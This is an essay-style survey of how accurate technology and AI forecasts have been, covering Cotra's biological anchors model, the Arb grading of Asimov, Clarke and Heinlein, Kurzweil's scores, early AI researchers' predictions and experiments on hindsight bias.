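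Even if every forecast for 2025 and 2026 proved correct, that would tell us only a little about 2027. A reader of the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the scenario contains two stories. In the first, AI improves fairly steadily until early 2027, and in the second, it leaps ahead and takes over most office work. Many people who reject the second story could have written the first. The newsletter similarly argued that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect slower progress predict much the same events until very capable AI arrives. Lifland thought this was overstated, because some evidence should separate the two views earlier if people look for it carefully. A measured acceleration caused by AI is such evidence, which is why METR's estimate matters so much.

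### A model that failed on one number

Ajeya Cotra, who later investigated the Hugging Face attack, published her "biological anchors" forecast in 2020. She used biological comparisons, such as the computing a human brain does in a lifetime, to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI that could transform the world. She then estimated when somebody could afford it, based on how much companies would spend, how much computing a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed.

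In 2026, a reviewer who co-wrote "AI 2027" looked back at Cotra's forecast. Her estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, so she had more or less predicted the boom in data centres, which the reviewer calls an impressive achievement. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the reviewer puts the real figure at 200%.

The difference compounds. If algorithms improve by 30% a year, the same hardware can do 3.7 times as much after five years (1.3^5). At 200% a year, it can do 243 times as much (3^5). Cutting the computing needed by a factor of a thousand through better algorithms alone would take 26 years at the slower rate and a little over six at the faster one. An error this large in one input can make a forecast wrong even if the other estimates are good.

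Cotra had taken the 30% mainly from one paper, which measured how much less computing people needed over time to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program. Later research found that the apparent rate varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and most of the simple improvements had already been made, whereas companies at the frontier were working on hard tasks with many improvements left to find. Cotra had said she was least sure of this part of her forecast. She had also adjusted the rate downward where someone else might have adjusted it upward, and her smaller errors happened to be in the same direction.

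One early critic warned that such an elaborate model might really depend on one or two numbers, and he was right. But he was mostly wrong about which number would fail. He thought the weak one was the hardware assumption, which turned out to be fine, and he mentioned algorithms only as a second example.

An input to Cotra's forecast has failed so far, but her date is still open because AI has not yet transformed the world in the sense she meant. A much faster rate of improvement suggests that the date was too late. Her success in forecasting spending is also not independent of Kokotajlo's. He told Collier that he had been looking at work by Cotra in 2021 and had extrapolated its trends to predict how large and expensive models would become. Much of the credit for both predictions of AI's cost therefore belongs to Cotra's analysis.

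### Why bold forecasts run high while experts run low

These four forecasts are famous, and their authors are not typical. For a wider sample, Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded a dozen predictions about 2025 made from 2023 to 2025. Nine overestimated AI progress. Elon Musk had thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then, and someone else had offered to bet up to $100,000 that AGI would exist by the end of the year. The only simply correct prediction came from a sceptic, Gary Marcus, who had said that no AI system would manage more than four of a list of hard tasks. Taylor had underestimated how well language models would solve a word puzzle.

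The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. In 2026 it reported that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

The two findings can both be true, and Taylor, who calls her collection a convenience sample, gives the main reason. People who expect little to happen next year rarely announce it, so a collection of notable predictions comes mostly from those who expect a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI improves by 10 points in a year, and that a large group of experts made forecasts that follow a bell curve with a mean of 8 points and a standard deviation of 3. The median forecast is then 2 points too low. But if only the experts who expect at least 12 points publish their forecasts,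 about 9% of the group will publish, and every published forecast will be too high. The experts would seem to exaggerate if judged by their published predictions, even though a survey of the whole group would show that they are typically too cautious.

The form of the question matters too. A panel estimating how far AI will get can guess too high or too low, whereas a bold prediction usually names something spectacular with a deadline, and fails if AI falls even slightly short. One bold prediction that Taylor marked false gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics in 2025. None did, but one failure cannot refute a 60% estimate. Another came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all code within three to six months. Taylor marked this false as of September 2025. In January 2026, according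 to Observer, the head of Anthropic's coding product claimed that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's own code. If he was right, AI reached Amodei's figure at Anthropic within a year of the prediction, but the claim doesn't cover code written elsewhere.

The same people can also forecast too high on one question and too low on another. In a survey about 2025 that AI Futures Project cites, forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, so it would be misleading to call them either optimists or pessimists about AI.

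Kokotajlo draws a stronger lesson from the past decade. He told Collier that "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked", and that the people who were too bullish are clearly outnumbered by those who dismissed AGI as science fiction. The panel's low median gives him some support, but Taylor's sample counts against trusting bold forecasts with short deadlines. Kokotajlo names Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, among the people who were "most right", because Legg was already predicting in the 2000s that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. This example is weaker than it sounds, since the forecast still has about three years to run.

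## How often earlier technology forecasters were right

To measure how often old forecasts were right, researchers have to choose forecasters for a reason other than their successes, collect all their predictions, and judge whether each one came true.

### Three science-fiction writers

The economist Tyler Cowen asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, and warned against looking only at those who are famous for having been right. Karnofsky set out to answer him in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had a stake in the result, because he was then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. In 2022 he had a consultancy, Arb Research, grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He picked them because people call them the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century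 science fiction, and he says he did not try the exercise on anyone else and then discard the result.

Arb looked only at the three men's nonfiction. It gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the total, and searched them by software and by eye for predictions that involved technology. Contractors then marked each prediction as unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss", and rated its difficulty on the five-point scale that the grader of "What 2026 Looks Like" later borrowed. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The table gives Karnofsky's counts for predictions with a horizon of at least thirty years. The percentages exclude ambiguous cases and near misses, which the last row lists.

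| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 of 52 right (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| About technology alone | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Difficult (4 or 5 out of 5) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Difficult, dated and about technology alone | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 0 of 1 |
| Ambiguous or near misses (out of all) | 14 | 48 | 7 |

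Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Arb's own report, concludes that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

Some early forecasts were strikingly accurate. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in the works, and that people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw in 1964 that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. But in 1949 he had expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein predicted in one text that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that medicine would conquer it, so one of the two predictions was bound to be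 right.

All three men predicted technology's capabilities more accurately than its effects on the economy or culture. Subtracting the second row of the table from the first shows that Asimov was right on 32% of those wider predictions, Clarke on 40% and Heinlein on 19%. Kokotajlo's scenario had the same weakness.

The bottom rows need more caution. Asimov's 83% is based on six predictions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to nearly 100%. The difficulty ratings are also suspect. Asimov and Clarke were right more often on difficult predictions than on their predictions overall, which is odd if the ratings measured difficulty. The raters already knew what had happened, and Arb's description of the highest difficulty level begins with the word "prescient", which hardly fits a failed prediction. However, Heinlein's results do not show this pattern, since nearly all his difficult predictions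 were wrong.

Readers of the study doubted that the sample was as neutral as it looked. One suggested that science-fiction writers become classics partly because their futures have not come to seem silly, and gave C. S. Lewis's space novels as an example of books that suffered because theirs did. Another pointed out that Asimov was a well-known futurologist whom television programmes invited to talk about the future, not just a clever man who happened to make predictions.

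A hit rate also leaves out developments that a forecaster failed to mention. Scientific American's review of Asimov's 1964 predictions notes that he did not foresee the Internet, but a grader cannot count that omission as a wrong prediction because he made no prediction about it.

### Futurists from a Wikipedia list

A former Google engineer repeated the exercise with different forecasters and got far lower figures. He chose them from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. If a prediction joined two claims with "and", both had to be true. He did not score predictions that something "may" happen, because nothing could prove them wrong.

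Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting ever-faster technological progress, was right on 4 of 59 predictions, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on roughly the first half of his 1997 book *Visions*. *Futurewise* (1998), by the business speaker Patrick Dixon, scored highest, at 10%. Three others on the list had made few predictions whose dates had passed, and the engineer found none of those correct. He judged the predictions of two more, including Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, too vague to score as a percentage.

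Kurzweil's score depends heavily on who grades him. An admirer had credited him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". The engineer's 7% comes from the Wikipedia list that the admirer cited. Two projects in which volunteers assessed predictions he made in 1999 produced results between these figures. Of the predictions for 2009, the volunteers found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For the 2019 predictions, 52% of their marks were plainly "false" and about 12% were plainly "true".

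The engineer also objected to the 12%. Volunteers had skipped predictions as they liked, so a count of all their marks is not a count of predictions. When he averaged the marks for each prediction instead, only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true". That correction is fair, but averaging makes Kurzweil look both right and wrong less often, because one dissenting volunteer can pull a prediction out of the top or bottom category. Only 32 of the 105, or 30%, averaged out close to "false".

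Some of the predictions counted as Kurzweil's failures may just have come true late. He expected people to be forming deep relationships with automated personalities by 2019, and some chatbot users were doing so a few years later. Scoring predictions only as right or wrong doesn't distinguish those that came true late from those that never did. For this reason, when researchers at Bryce Space and Technology examined technology forecasts from 17 documents, they recorded both whether and when each event had happened.

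The engineer also asked whether the correct predictions were correct for the right reasons, since a prediction can come true by luck. Dixon said that software would always have bugs, and it still does. He expected this because new computers came out so often that programmers would always be busy rewriting old programs for them, but such rewriting causes few of the bugs people meet. He was also right that careful people would back up their data online. But his reason was that they would otherwise need thousands of floppy disks, when portable disks with far more room were already common. If these two reasons were wrong, the 10% figure overstates his foresight.

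For contrast, the engineer looked at some people outside the list. Steve Yegge, a programmer, made nine predictions about computing in 2004 and was right on about half. Internal memos by Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s gave no dates to score, but they described in detail how important the web browser would become and explained why it threatened the company's business. The engineer concludes that accurate forecasters know their subject deeply and study their own mistakes, whereas the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. This is plausible, but he admits that he chose the accurate forecasters from memory. He remembered them because they had been right, so they cannot show how often people with deep knowledge are wrong. He also notes that Microsoft's later chief executive, who was no less well informed, saw "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

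### How much vagueness to forgive

Much of the difference between the two studies comes from how they treat vague wording. Asimov wrote that the consequences of waste and pollution would become "more apparent and unbearable with time". Arb marked this as unambiguously right. The engineer would not have scored it, because Asimov was predicting only that an existing trend would go somewhat further. Arb gave the same mark to a prediction that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". The engineer considers that prediction impossible to refute.

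Reading predictions strictly can also discard useful evidence. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. The engineer marked this wrong, pointing to the "and". Neural networks were in very wide use by 2019 and had become the basis of modern AI, but genetic algorithms, which improve a program by imitating natural selection, had not spread in the same way. The prediction is false as stated, but it deserves some credit as evidence of what Kurzweil understood about the future of computing.

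Arb revised its scores when people disputed them. In 1949, Heinlein predicted that a giant radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft across the continent. Arb first marked this right, apparently because aircraft have autopilots. After a reader objected, Arb changed the mark to ambiguous, but the reader still considered the prediction a complete miss. Heinlein seems to have agreed with the reader, since he wrote in 1980 that such a system "ought to be built".

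Part of the effect of leniency can be calculated. Together, the three writers made 171 correct predictions, 218 wrong ones and 69 that were ambiguous or near misses. Karnofsky's method leaves out the last group, which gives 171 correct out of 389, or 44%. The engineer counts near misses as wrong. If all 69 were counted that way, the figure would be 171 out of 458, or 37%. Removing the vague successes would lower it further, though nobody has published a full recount. The engineer concedes that the three writers would still score well above his futurists. So leniency explains some of the gap, and the rest reflects a real difference between the people or the kinds of things they predicted.

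Karnofsky considers the track record Arb found "fine". He argues that the writers had some foresight, though it was far from perfect, and that they guessed casually, gave no probabilities and mostly gave no reasons. Researchers who forecast AI have surveyed experts, weighed objections and trained themselves to judge their own uncertainty, so he expects them to do better. Even if they only match Asimov or Heinlein, he thinks that is good enough to justify taking seriously the claim that AI will transform this century.

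The engineer replies that Karnofsky interprets the record too generously at every step. He says Karnofsky leaves out the near misses, counts the volunteers' marks for Kurzweil in a way that makes Kurzweil look more accurate, and then treats success on vague statements as evidence that precise ones are reliable. The engineer also doesn't accept that stating probabilities carefully makes a forecast reliable. He cites Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which could put the chance of transformative AI anywhere from 34% to 88%, depending on how much cheaper computing became. He argues that such a number is only as good as the guess behind it. Like the early critic of her model, he picked the wrong input but was right that one bad guess could make the whole estimate wrong.

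The lower figures weaken Karnofsky's last point less than his first. Someone who gives a forecast of enormous change a 5% chance of being right still has reason to prepare. But a hit rate from predictions about phones and satellites may not apply to such a forecast. A reader made this objection at the time, saying that machines taking over scientific research seemed far wilder than anything on Arb's list.

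### "The Year 2000"

Another reader doubted that serious effort helps at all. He thought think-tank and consultancy forecasters care more about looking respectable than about being right, so he expected their forecasts to be somewhat worse than the science-fiction writers'. A famous think-tank book, *The Year 2000* (1967), allows a rough check. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, wrote it with his colleague Anthony Wiener. It lists 100 technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century.

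*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) relies on an academic assessment that Richard Albright published in 2002. Albright had eight experts independently rate each forecast on a scale from 1, "Bingo", through 3, "Not Yet", to 5, "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which he counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts directly to homes. Among the worst were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining.

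The professionals were right at almost the same rate as Arb found for Asimov and Clarke. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different scales and nobody knows which set of predictions was harder. Albright's experts disagreed most about the predictions with the vaguest wording, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

The professional forecasters do seem overconfident. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each of the 100 innovations on their list, one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to happen by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these opinions. Muehlhauser considers a charitable reading in which "very likely" meant a chance of perhaps 65%. He rejects it because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, on which Kahn and Wiener would accept even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5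 and 5 to 1 are probabilities between 17% and 83%. If everything on the first list was more likely than everything on the second, each item on the first had a probability above 83%, and at least 83 of the 100 should have come true.

The argument depends on taking a casual remark about betting literally. But even on the charitable reading, Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, since 45% is well below 65%. Karnofsky points out that a forecaster can be right about half the time on interesting questions, which is worth something, and still be foolish to sound certain. This distinction is useful for reading old essays, because when people remember only the correct half of the forecasts, the certainty looks like insight.

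### What early AI researchers expected

In a second 2016 study, Muehlhauser traced many famous AI predictions to their sources to test the usual complaint that researchers have always promised human-level machines within twenty years. He found that optimism was common among the field's founders from 1956 to about 1973. After that, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as something they might see within a few decades. The boom of the early 1980s was about "expert systems", programs that did one commercially useful job, such as configuring orders for new computers.

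The extreme forecasts that he could confirm in print come from very few people. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". I. J. Good moved his guess from 1978 to about 1994. John McCarthy is supposed to have started Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade, but the source for this is another researcher's 1988 book.

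The most extreme quotation is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied it at the time and later called the quotation made up. The article did contain errors, such as giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and suggesting that a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor could explore the Moon by itself for months. Minsky's own account is also imperfect evidence. He recalled sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing it is from 1981.

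Simon's forecast is harder to excuse. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks this is less extreme in context, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in the work at which they are least inferior, even if machines are better at everything. The context therefore softens Simon's forecast about employment, but not his forecast about what machines could do, which failed.

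A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field said when they expected computers with adult human-level intelligence. Of these, 27% said within twenty years, 32% said twenty to fifty years, and 42% said more than fifty (the figures are rounded). So nearly three-quarters did not share the founders' optimism. Yet 59% expected such a machine by 2022, and on most readings nobody had built one by then. The typical researcher was too early, but by less than is often claimed.

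These sources also have a denominator problem. About 70% of the entries in one widely used collection of individual AI forecasts come from three groups: the founders, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people questioned by a single interviewer in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser guesses that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms would have persuaded him to resist the founders' optimism at the time, but says he cannot be confident of it.

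### Scoring by language model

Studies like Arb's are rare partly because they are slow. Arb's took about eight weeks of one person's work, five of them spent collecting texts. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer, of the organisation Sage, tested whether language models could do the remaining work of finding the predictions in a text and scoring them. Spicer used an article Asimov wrote for the Toronto Star because Arb had already scored it.

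OpenAI's GPT-4o found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. A later model, o1, which reasons at length before it answers, found between 12 and 17. In a run Spicer considered typical, the model listed 15 predictions. These included 10 of the 14 on Arb's list, and 7 of those 10 got the same score Arb had given. The four it missed included two about birth rates, which it may have excluded as unrelated to technology, and one about a return to the Moon, which it had probably merged with another prediction about space.

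Seven out of ten overstates the agreement, because only half of Arb's 14 predictions were both found and scored alike. The model's scores were at first mostly harsher than Arb's, so Spicer adjusted the instructions several times to bring them closer, and then measured the agreement on the same article. A proper test would use an article that played no part in the adjustment. A more serious problem is that agreement with Arb is not the same as accuracy. The engineer who graded the Wikipedia futurists would say that Arb was too kind, and by his standard the model may have been more accurate before Spicer adjusted the instructions.

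The trial included one useful check: the model gave a reason for each score, which readers can dispute. Arb went further and paid readers for every correction it accepted. One reader questioned a 1990 prediction attributed to Asimov, that people would build permanent cities in space within ten years, because it seemed far wilder than his others. Arb checked the book, found that the passage gave no such date, and moved the prediction to the unresolved group. Paying for corrections would work equally well for a model's scores.

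Scoring is easier to automate for new forecasts, because people can fix the question and the probability in advance. Researchers can then use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In one recent system that generates its own questions, having a model break each question into parts improved the system's score from 0.141 to 0.132. As Spicer points out, no such measure suits Asimov's article. A grader would have to invent his probabilities.

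### What one successful prediction is worth

Clarke made 129 correct predictions and 148 wrong ones, enough for a selective article to present him as either a prophet or a crank. Under strict grading, fewer predictions count as correct, but some still do. An author who is right only 5% of the time and makes 60 independent predictions has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^60).

Arb's figures show that a single correct prediction reveals little about its author's record. Suppose a reader finds a correct prediction by an unknown author and thinks it equally likely that the author has Asimov's record or Heinlein's. If the prediction is ordinary, the odds are only 1.4 to 1 in favour of Asimov's record (a success rate of 44% against 32%). If it is difficult, the odds are 8 to 1 (48% against 6%), but Heinlein had only one difficult success, and a second would reduce them to 4 to 1.

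Even these odds hold only if the reader came across the prediction by chance. Someone who searched an author's work for a difficult prediction that came true would have found one in both Asimov and Heinlein, so finding one does not distinguish between them. Most striking old essays reach modern readers after such a search. The best remedy is to read the author's other predictions, as Arb did. An author who left only one or two has no track record, so the case for foresight has to rest on the reasoning in the text, as it does for Wiener's account of a machine that wins by the wrong rule.

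## How knowing the outcome changes the reading of old documents

To judge the reasoning in an old text, a reader has to set aside what happened later. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence, showed how hard this is in her 1962 book on the signals that American officials missed before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. After the event a signal is "always crystal clear", she wrote, but beforehand it is obscure and could mean several things. Her book strongly influenced the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, as he recalls in *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his early papers. For his doctorate he devised experiments to measure the effect of hindsight and to separate it from what people actually learn from knowing the outcome.

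### A war the students did not know

The experiments appeared in a 1975 paper, Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal reprinted as a classic in 2003. In the first one, students read a passage of about 150 words on the war that the British began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in November 1814. The passage contains reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the terrain suited their tactics. The older British commanders were used to fighting on plains, and the British officers learned caution "only after sharp reverses".

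Fischhoff randomly divided 100 students in Jerusalem into five groups of 20. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four read the same passage with a final sentence that presented a different one of four outcomes as true. The British won, so three of these four groups read a false ending. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

| Outcome | Average estimate, no outcome given | Average estimate, this outcome given as true |
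|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students who believed that an outcome had happened thought it had been more likely all along. Fischhoff repeated the experiment with another class and with three other events, a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy. The estimate rose in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The 23.4-point rise for a British victory was the largest of these, so it is not typical.

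Learning that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If a reader in 1965 would have given a prediction a 10% chance, doubling the odds from 1-to-9 to 2-to-9 would raise that to 18%. The odds rose by a larger factor for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, as most old warnings did to most people.

The false outcomes matter for AI because they show that believing an event happened is enough to change how people read about it, even if it never did. Nobody yet knows whether I. J. Good's intelligence explosion will occur, but a reader in 2026 who is sure that it has begun is in the same position as a student who has just read that the Gurkhas won.

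Fischhoff also asked students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact in the passage had been to the outcome. One fact was that the officers learned caution after their reverses, which may help an army recover. In a class of 80, students who believed that the British had won gave this fact an average rating of 5.78, compared with 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who knew no outcome. The remark that the campaign "was not glorious" seemed most relevant to students who thought the British had lost.

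Other ratings are harder to explain. Students who believed the Gurkhas had won rated the Gurkhas' bravery and favourable ground at only 4.11, while students who knew no outcome rated them at 5.50. Knowing the outcome clearly changed which facts seemed to matter, often but not always in favour of facts that fitted it. Each group had about 16 students, so some of the odd ratings may be due to chance.

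Later psychologists built a fuller account on findings like these. According to *I knew it all along*, people who know an outcome search for earlier facts that agree with it, then give those facts more weight than facts that don't. Something similar may happen when readers treat one paragraph on the intelligence explosion as the main point of Good's 1965 paper and skip 34 pages on memory and neurons.

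### Learning from the outcome, or only thinking so

It can be sensible to raise an estimate of how likely an event was after it happens. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four wars like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas win a fifth war, the judge should think such victories more likely than before. The first experiment cannot show whether the students were learning this way or fooling themselves.

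In the second experiment, Fischhoff therefore gave 80 students an outcome for each event and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. If they could, their answers should have matched those of students who did not know the outcome. Instead, they gave a higher average probability for 13 of the 16 outcomes. The mean difference was 9.2 percentage points, almost as large as when students knew the outcome and were not asked to ignore it.

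In the third experiment, 94 students guessed what other students had answered. Those who knew an outcome attributed higher probabilities for it to people who did not know it, by 8.7 points on average. This experiment is the closest of the three to a historian's task, because a claim that informed people in the 1960s expected advanced AI is also a claim about what others believed without knowing the outcome. Fischhoff's students tended to overestimate how likely others had thought the outcome was.

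But the second experiment had no comparison group of its own, so Fischhoff used the students from the first. It also found almost no effect for the Gurkha war, his most famous example. Students who tried to ignore a British victory put its probability at 29.8%, against 29.4% for those who had never heard of it, and for two of the other outcomes the difference was reversed. Fischhoff saw no reason for this except chance. He may be right, but he designed the experiment to tell bias from learning, and it did not clearly show bias in this case.

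Psychologists also study hindsight bias by testing how people remember their own guesses. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* gives a simple example. Someone guesses that people use 30 muscles for talking, later learns that the answer is 72, and is then asked what the guess was. People tend to remember a number closer to 72 than the one they gave. In early 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union were, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the things they believed had happened. People who say they always expected the AI boom may be making the same mistake.

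### How well the finding has held up

*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect, with an average *d* of 0.60. *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals differ. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.60 means that someone who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than someone who doesn't about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if knowing it made no difference.

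The same team then repeated, with 608 people, a 1977 experiment about how likely the result of a scientific study was to occur again. They found an effect of 0.40, according to *On the psychology of experimental surprises* from FORRT, an organisation that promotes open research and keeps a public list of replications.

Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment in Brazil with 431 participants and a plan registered in advance, and got a different result. Their main comparisons showed no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. When they pooled all the comparisons in an exploratory analysis, they found an effect of 0.12, or about 53% on the scale above.

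If the Brazilian study divided its participants evenly into five groups, each comparison would have detected an effect of 0.60 about 98% of the time, but an effect of 0.12 only about one time in eight. Its result therefore contradicts Chen and colleagues on the size of the effect, but not on whether one exists. The abstract of *Hindsight Bias* gives a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.37, which also excludes 0.60. But that interval is oddly lopsided around the estimate of 0.12, so the lower end may be missing a minus sign. If it is, the true effect could be zero.

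FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's paper and two failures. The failures, one by Seda and colleagues and the other by Pinto in 2024, may well report the same data, so it would be a mistake to count them separately. Both dealt with depressive symptoms, and their summaries are nearly word for word the same.

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an older and much broader survey, combined 122 studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35, which falls between the two estimates. The size of the effect depended on how familiar people were with the task, and almanac-style factual questions could produce unusually large effects. The popular version describes a much larger bias. *Hindsight bias*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, uses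 the Gurkha experiment to show that people who know an answer "vastly overestimate" how obvious it was. A commenter looked up the paper that the essay credits and found no mention of Gurkhas.

The bias also has three parts that do not always change together: a shift in what people remember expecting, a feeling that the event was inevitable, and a feeling that they could have foreseen it. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of what they had expected moved 7.2 points towards the outcome, but they rated the outcome 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable than before.

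Rubin, who writes a newsletter on research methods, quotes a 2026 study in which Blank and colleagues conclude that psychologists have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. The evidence supports them. Knowing an outcome often raises people's estimates of how likely it was, and researchers have reproduced this many times. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) reports the effect both between people and within the same person over time. But the effect may be small or absent in a particular reader. A critic who dismisses praise of an old essay as "just hindsight bias" is making a claim that only a comparison with readers who don't know the outcome could support.

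Some of the bias may be a side effect of learning. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) builds on experiments in which people estimated the populations of countries and then learned some of the true figures. Afterwards, people's memories of their old estimates had shifted, but their estimates for other countries had improved. Similarly, someone who has watched neural networks succeed understands Good's remarks about them better than most of his first readers could, but for the same reason may forget how doubtful the remarks sounded.

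### Hindsight in written accounts

Most people learn of an old warning from an article about it, whose writer also knew the outcome. Wikipedia is useful for studying such writing because it keeps every version of an article, so researchers can compare what an article suggested before an event with what it suggested afterwards. Most articles about events show no hindsight bias, but articles about disasters do. *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (Oeberst, von der Beck and Cress, 2020) concludes that Wikipedia is less prone to the bias than individuals are.

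In *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?*, Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2023) investigated why some texts show more hindsight bias than others. They examined 40 Wikipedia articles and ran three experiments in which 720 people wrote or edited articles. The experiments separately varied how strongly the event called for an explanation, how much information writers had about its causes, and whether writers received rules about what an article should contain. Writers made an event look more foreseeable when it called more strongly for an explanation and when they had more information about its causes. The rules made no detectable difference.

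An article about who foresaw AI meets both conditions, because its readers badly want an explanation and its writer can find a cause for everything in sixty years of papers. Meuer and colleagues suggest that coverage of disasters, research reports and written expert opinions are especially at risk. Given their result on rules, an editor's instruction to stay neutral and cite sources may do little to help. A writer can cite every source accurately and still choose only the ones that point towards the outcome.

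### Remedies that researchers have tested

Warning people about hindsight bias has little effect. In *Debiasing media articles*, Nestler, Oeberst and Meuer (2021) tested a more demanding approach. They gave 164 people newspaper reports about a dam and asked them to write an article. Some learned that the dam had collapsed, and some received help in resisting hindsight. Ten raters then judged how strongly each article suggested the disaster, without knowing what information or help its writer had received.

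The help reduced bias in both the writers and their articles when it came before they started writing, but it had no effect on the articles when it came afterwards, as a prompt to revise. One plausible reason is that writers revising a finished draft keep the facts they selected to fit its direction. This suggests that someone writing about Good or Wiener would do better to choose quotations after considering how AI might have developed differently.

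Salmen and colleagues had people judge the same scenarios several times. In one version of the experiment, people first gave their judgments knowing the outcome. The researchers then asked them to judge from the viewpoint of someone who did not yet know it, and the probabilities they gave fell. People can evidently set aside a known outcome to some degree, although Fischhoff's students mostly did not do so enough.

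The evidence that writing predictions down in advance prevents hindsight bias is weaker than one might expect. Blank and colleagues tested whether preregistration (publishing a plan and predictions before collecting data) protects scientists from finding their own results unsurprising afterwards. They found no support for this in a sample of researchers presenting posters. A written prediction is still useful because it lets others check what was predicted, even though it may not stop its author from misremembering.

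### Two million diplomatic cables

Readers in the experiments see a single document, whereas in an archive each document that later seems important lies among thousands that do not. Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) used such an archive in *Predicting history* to test Arthur Danto's argument that even a perfect observer could not know an event's significance as it happened.

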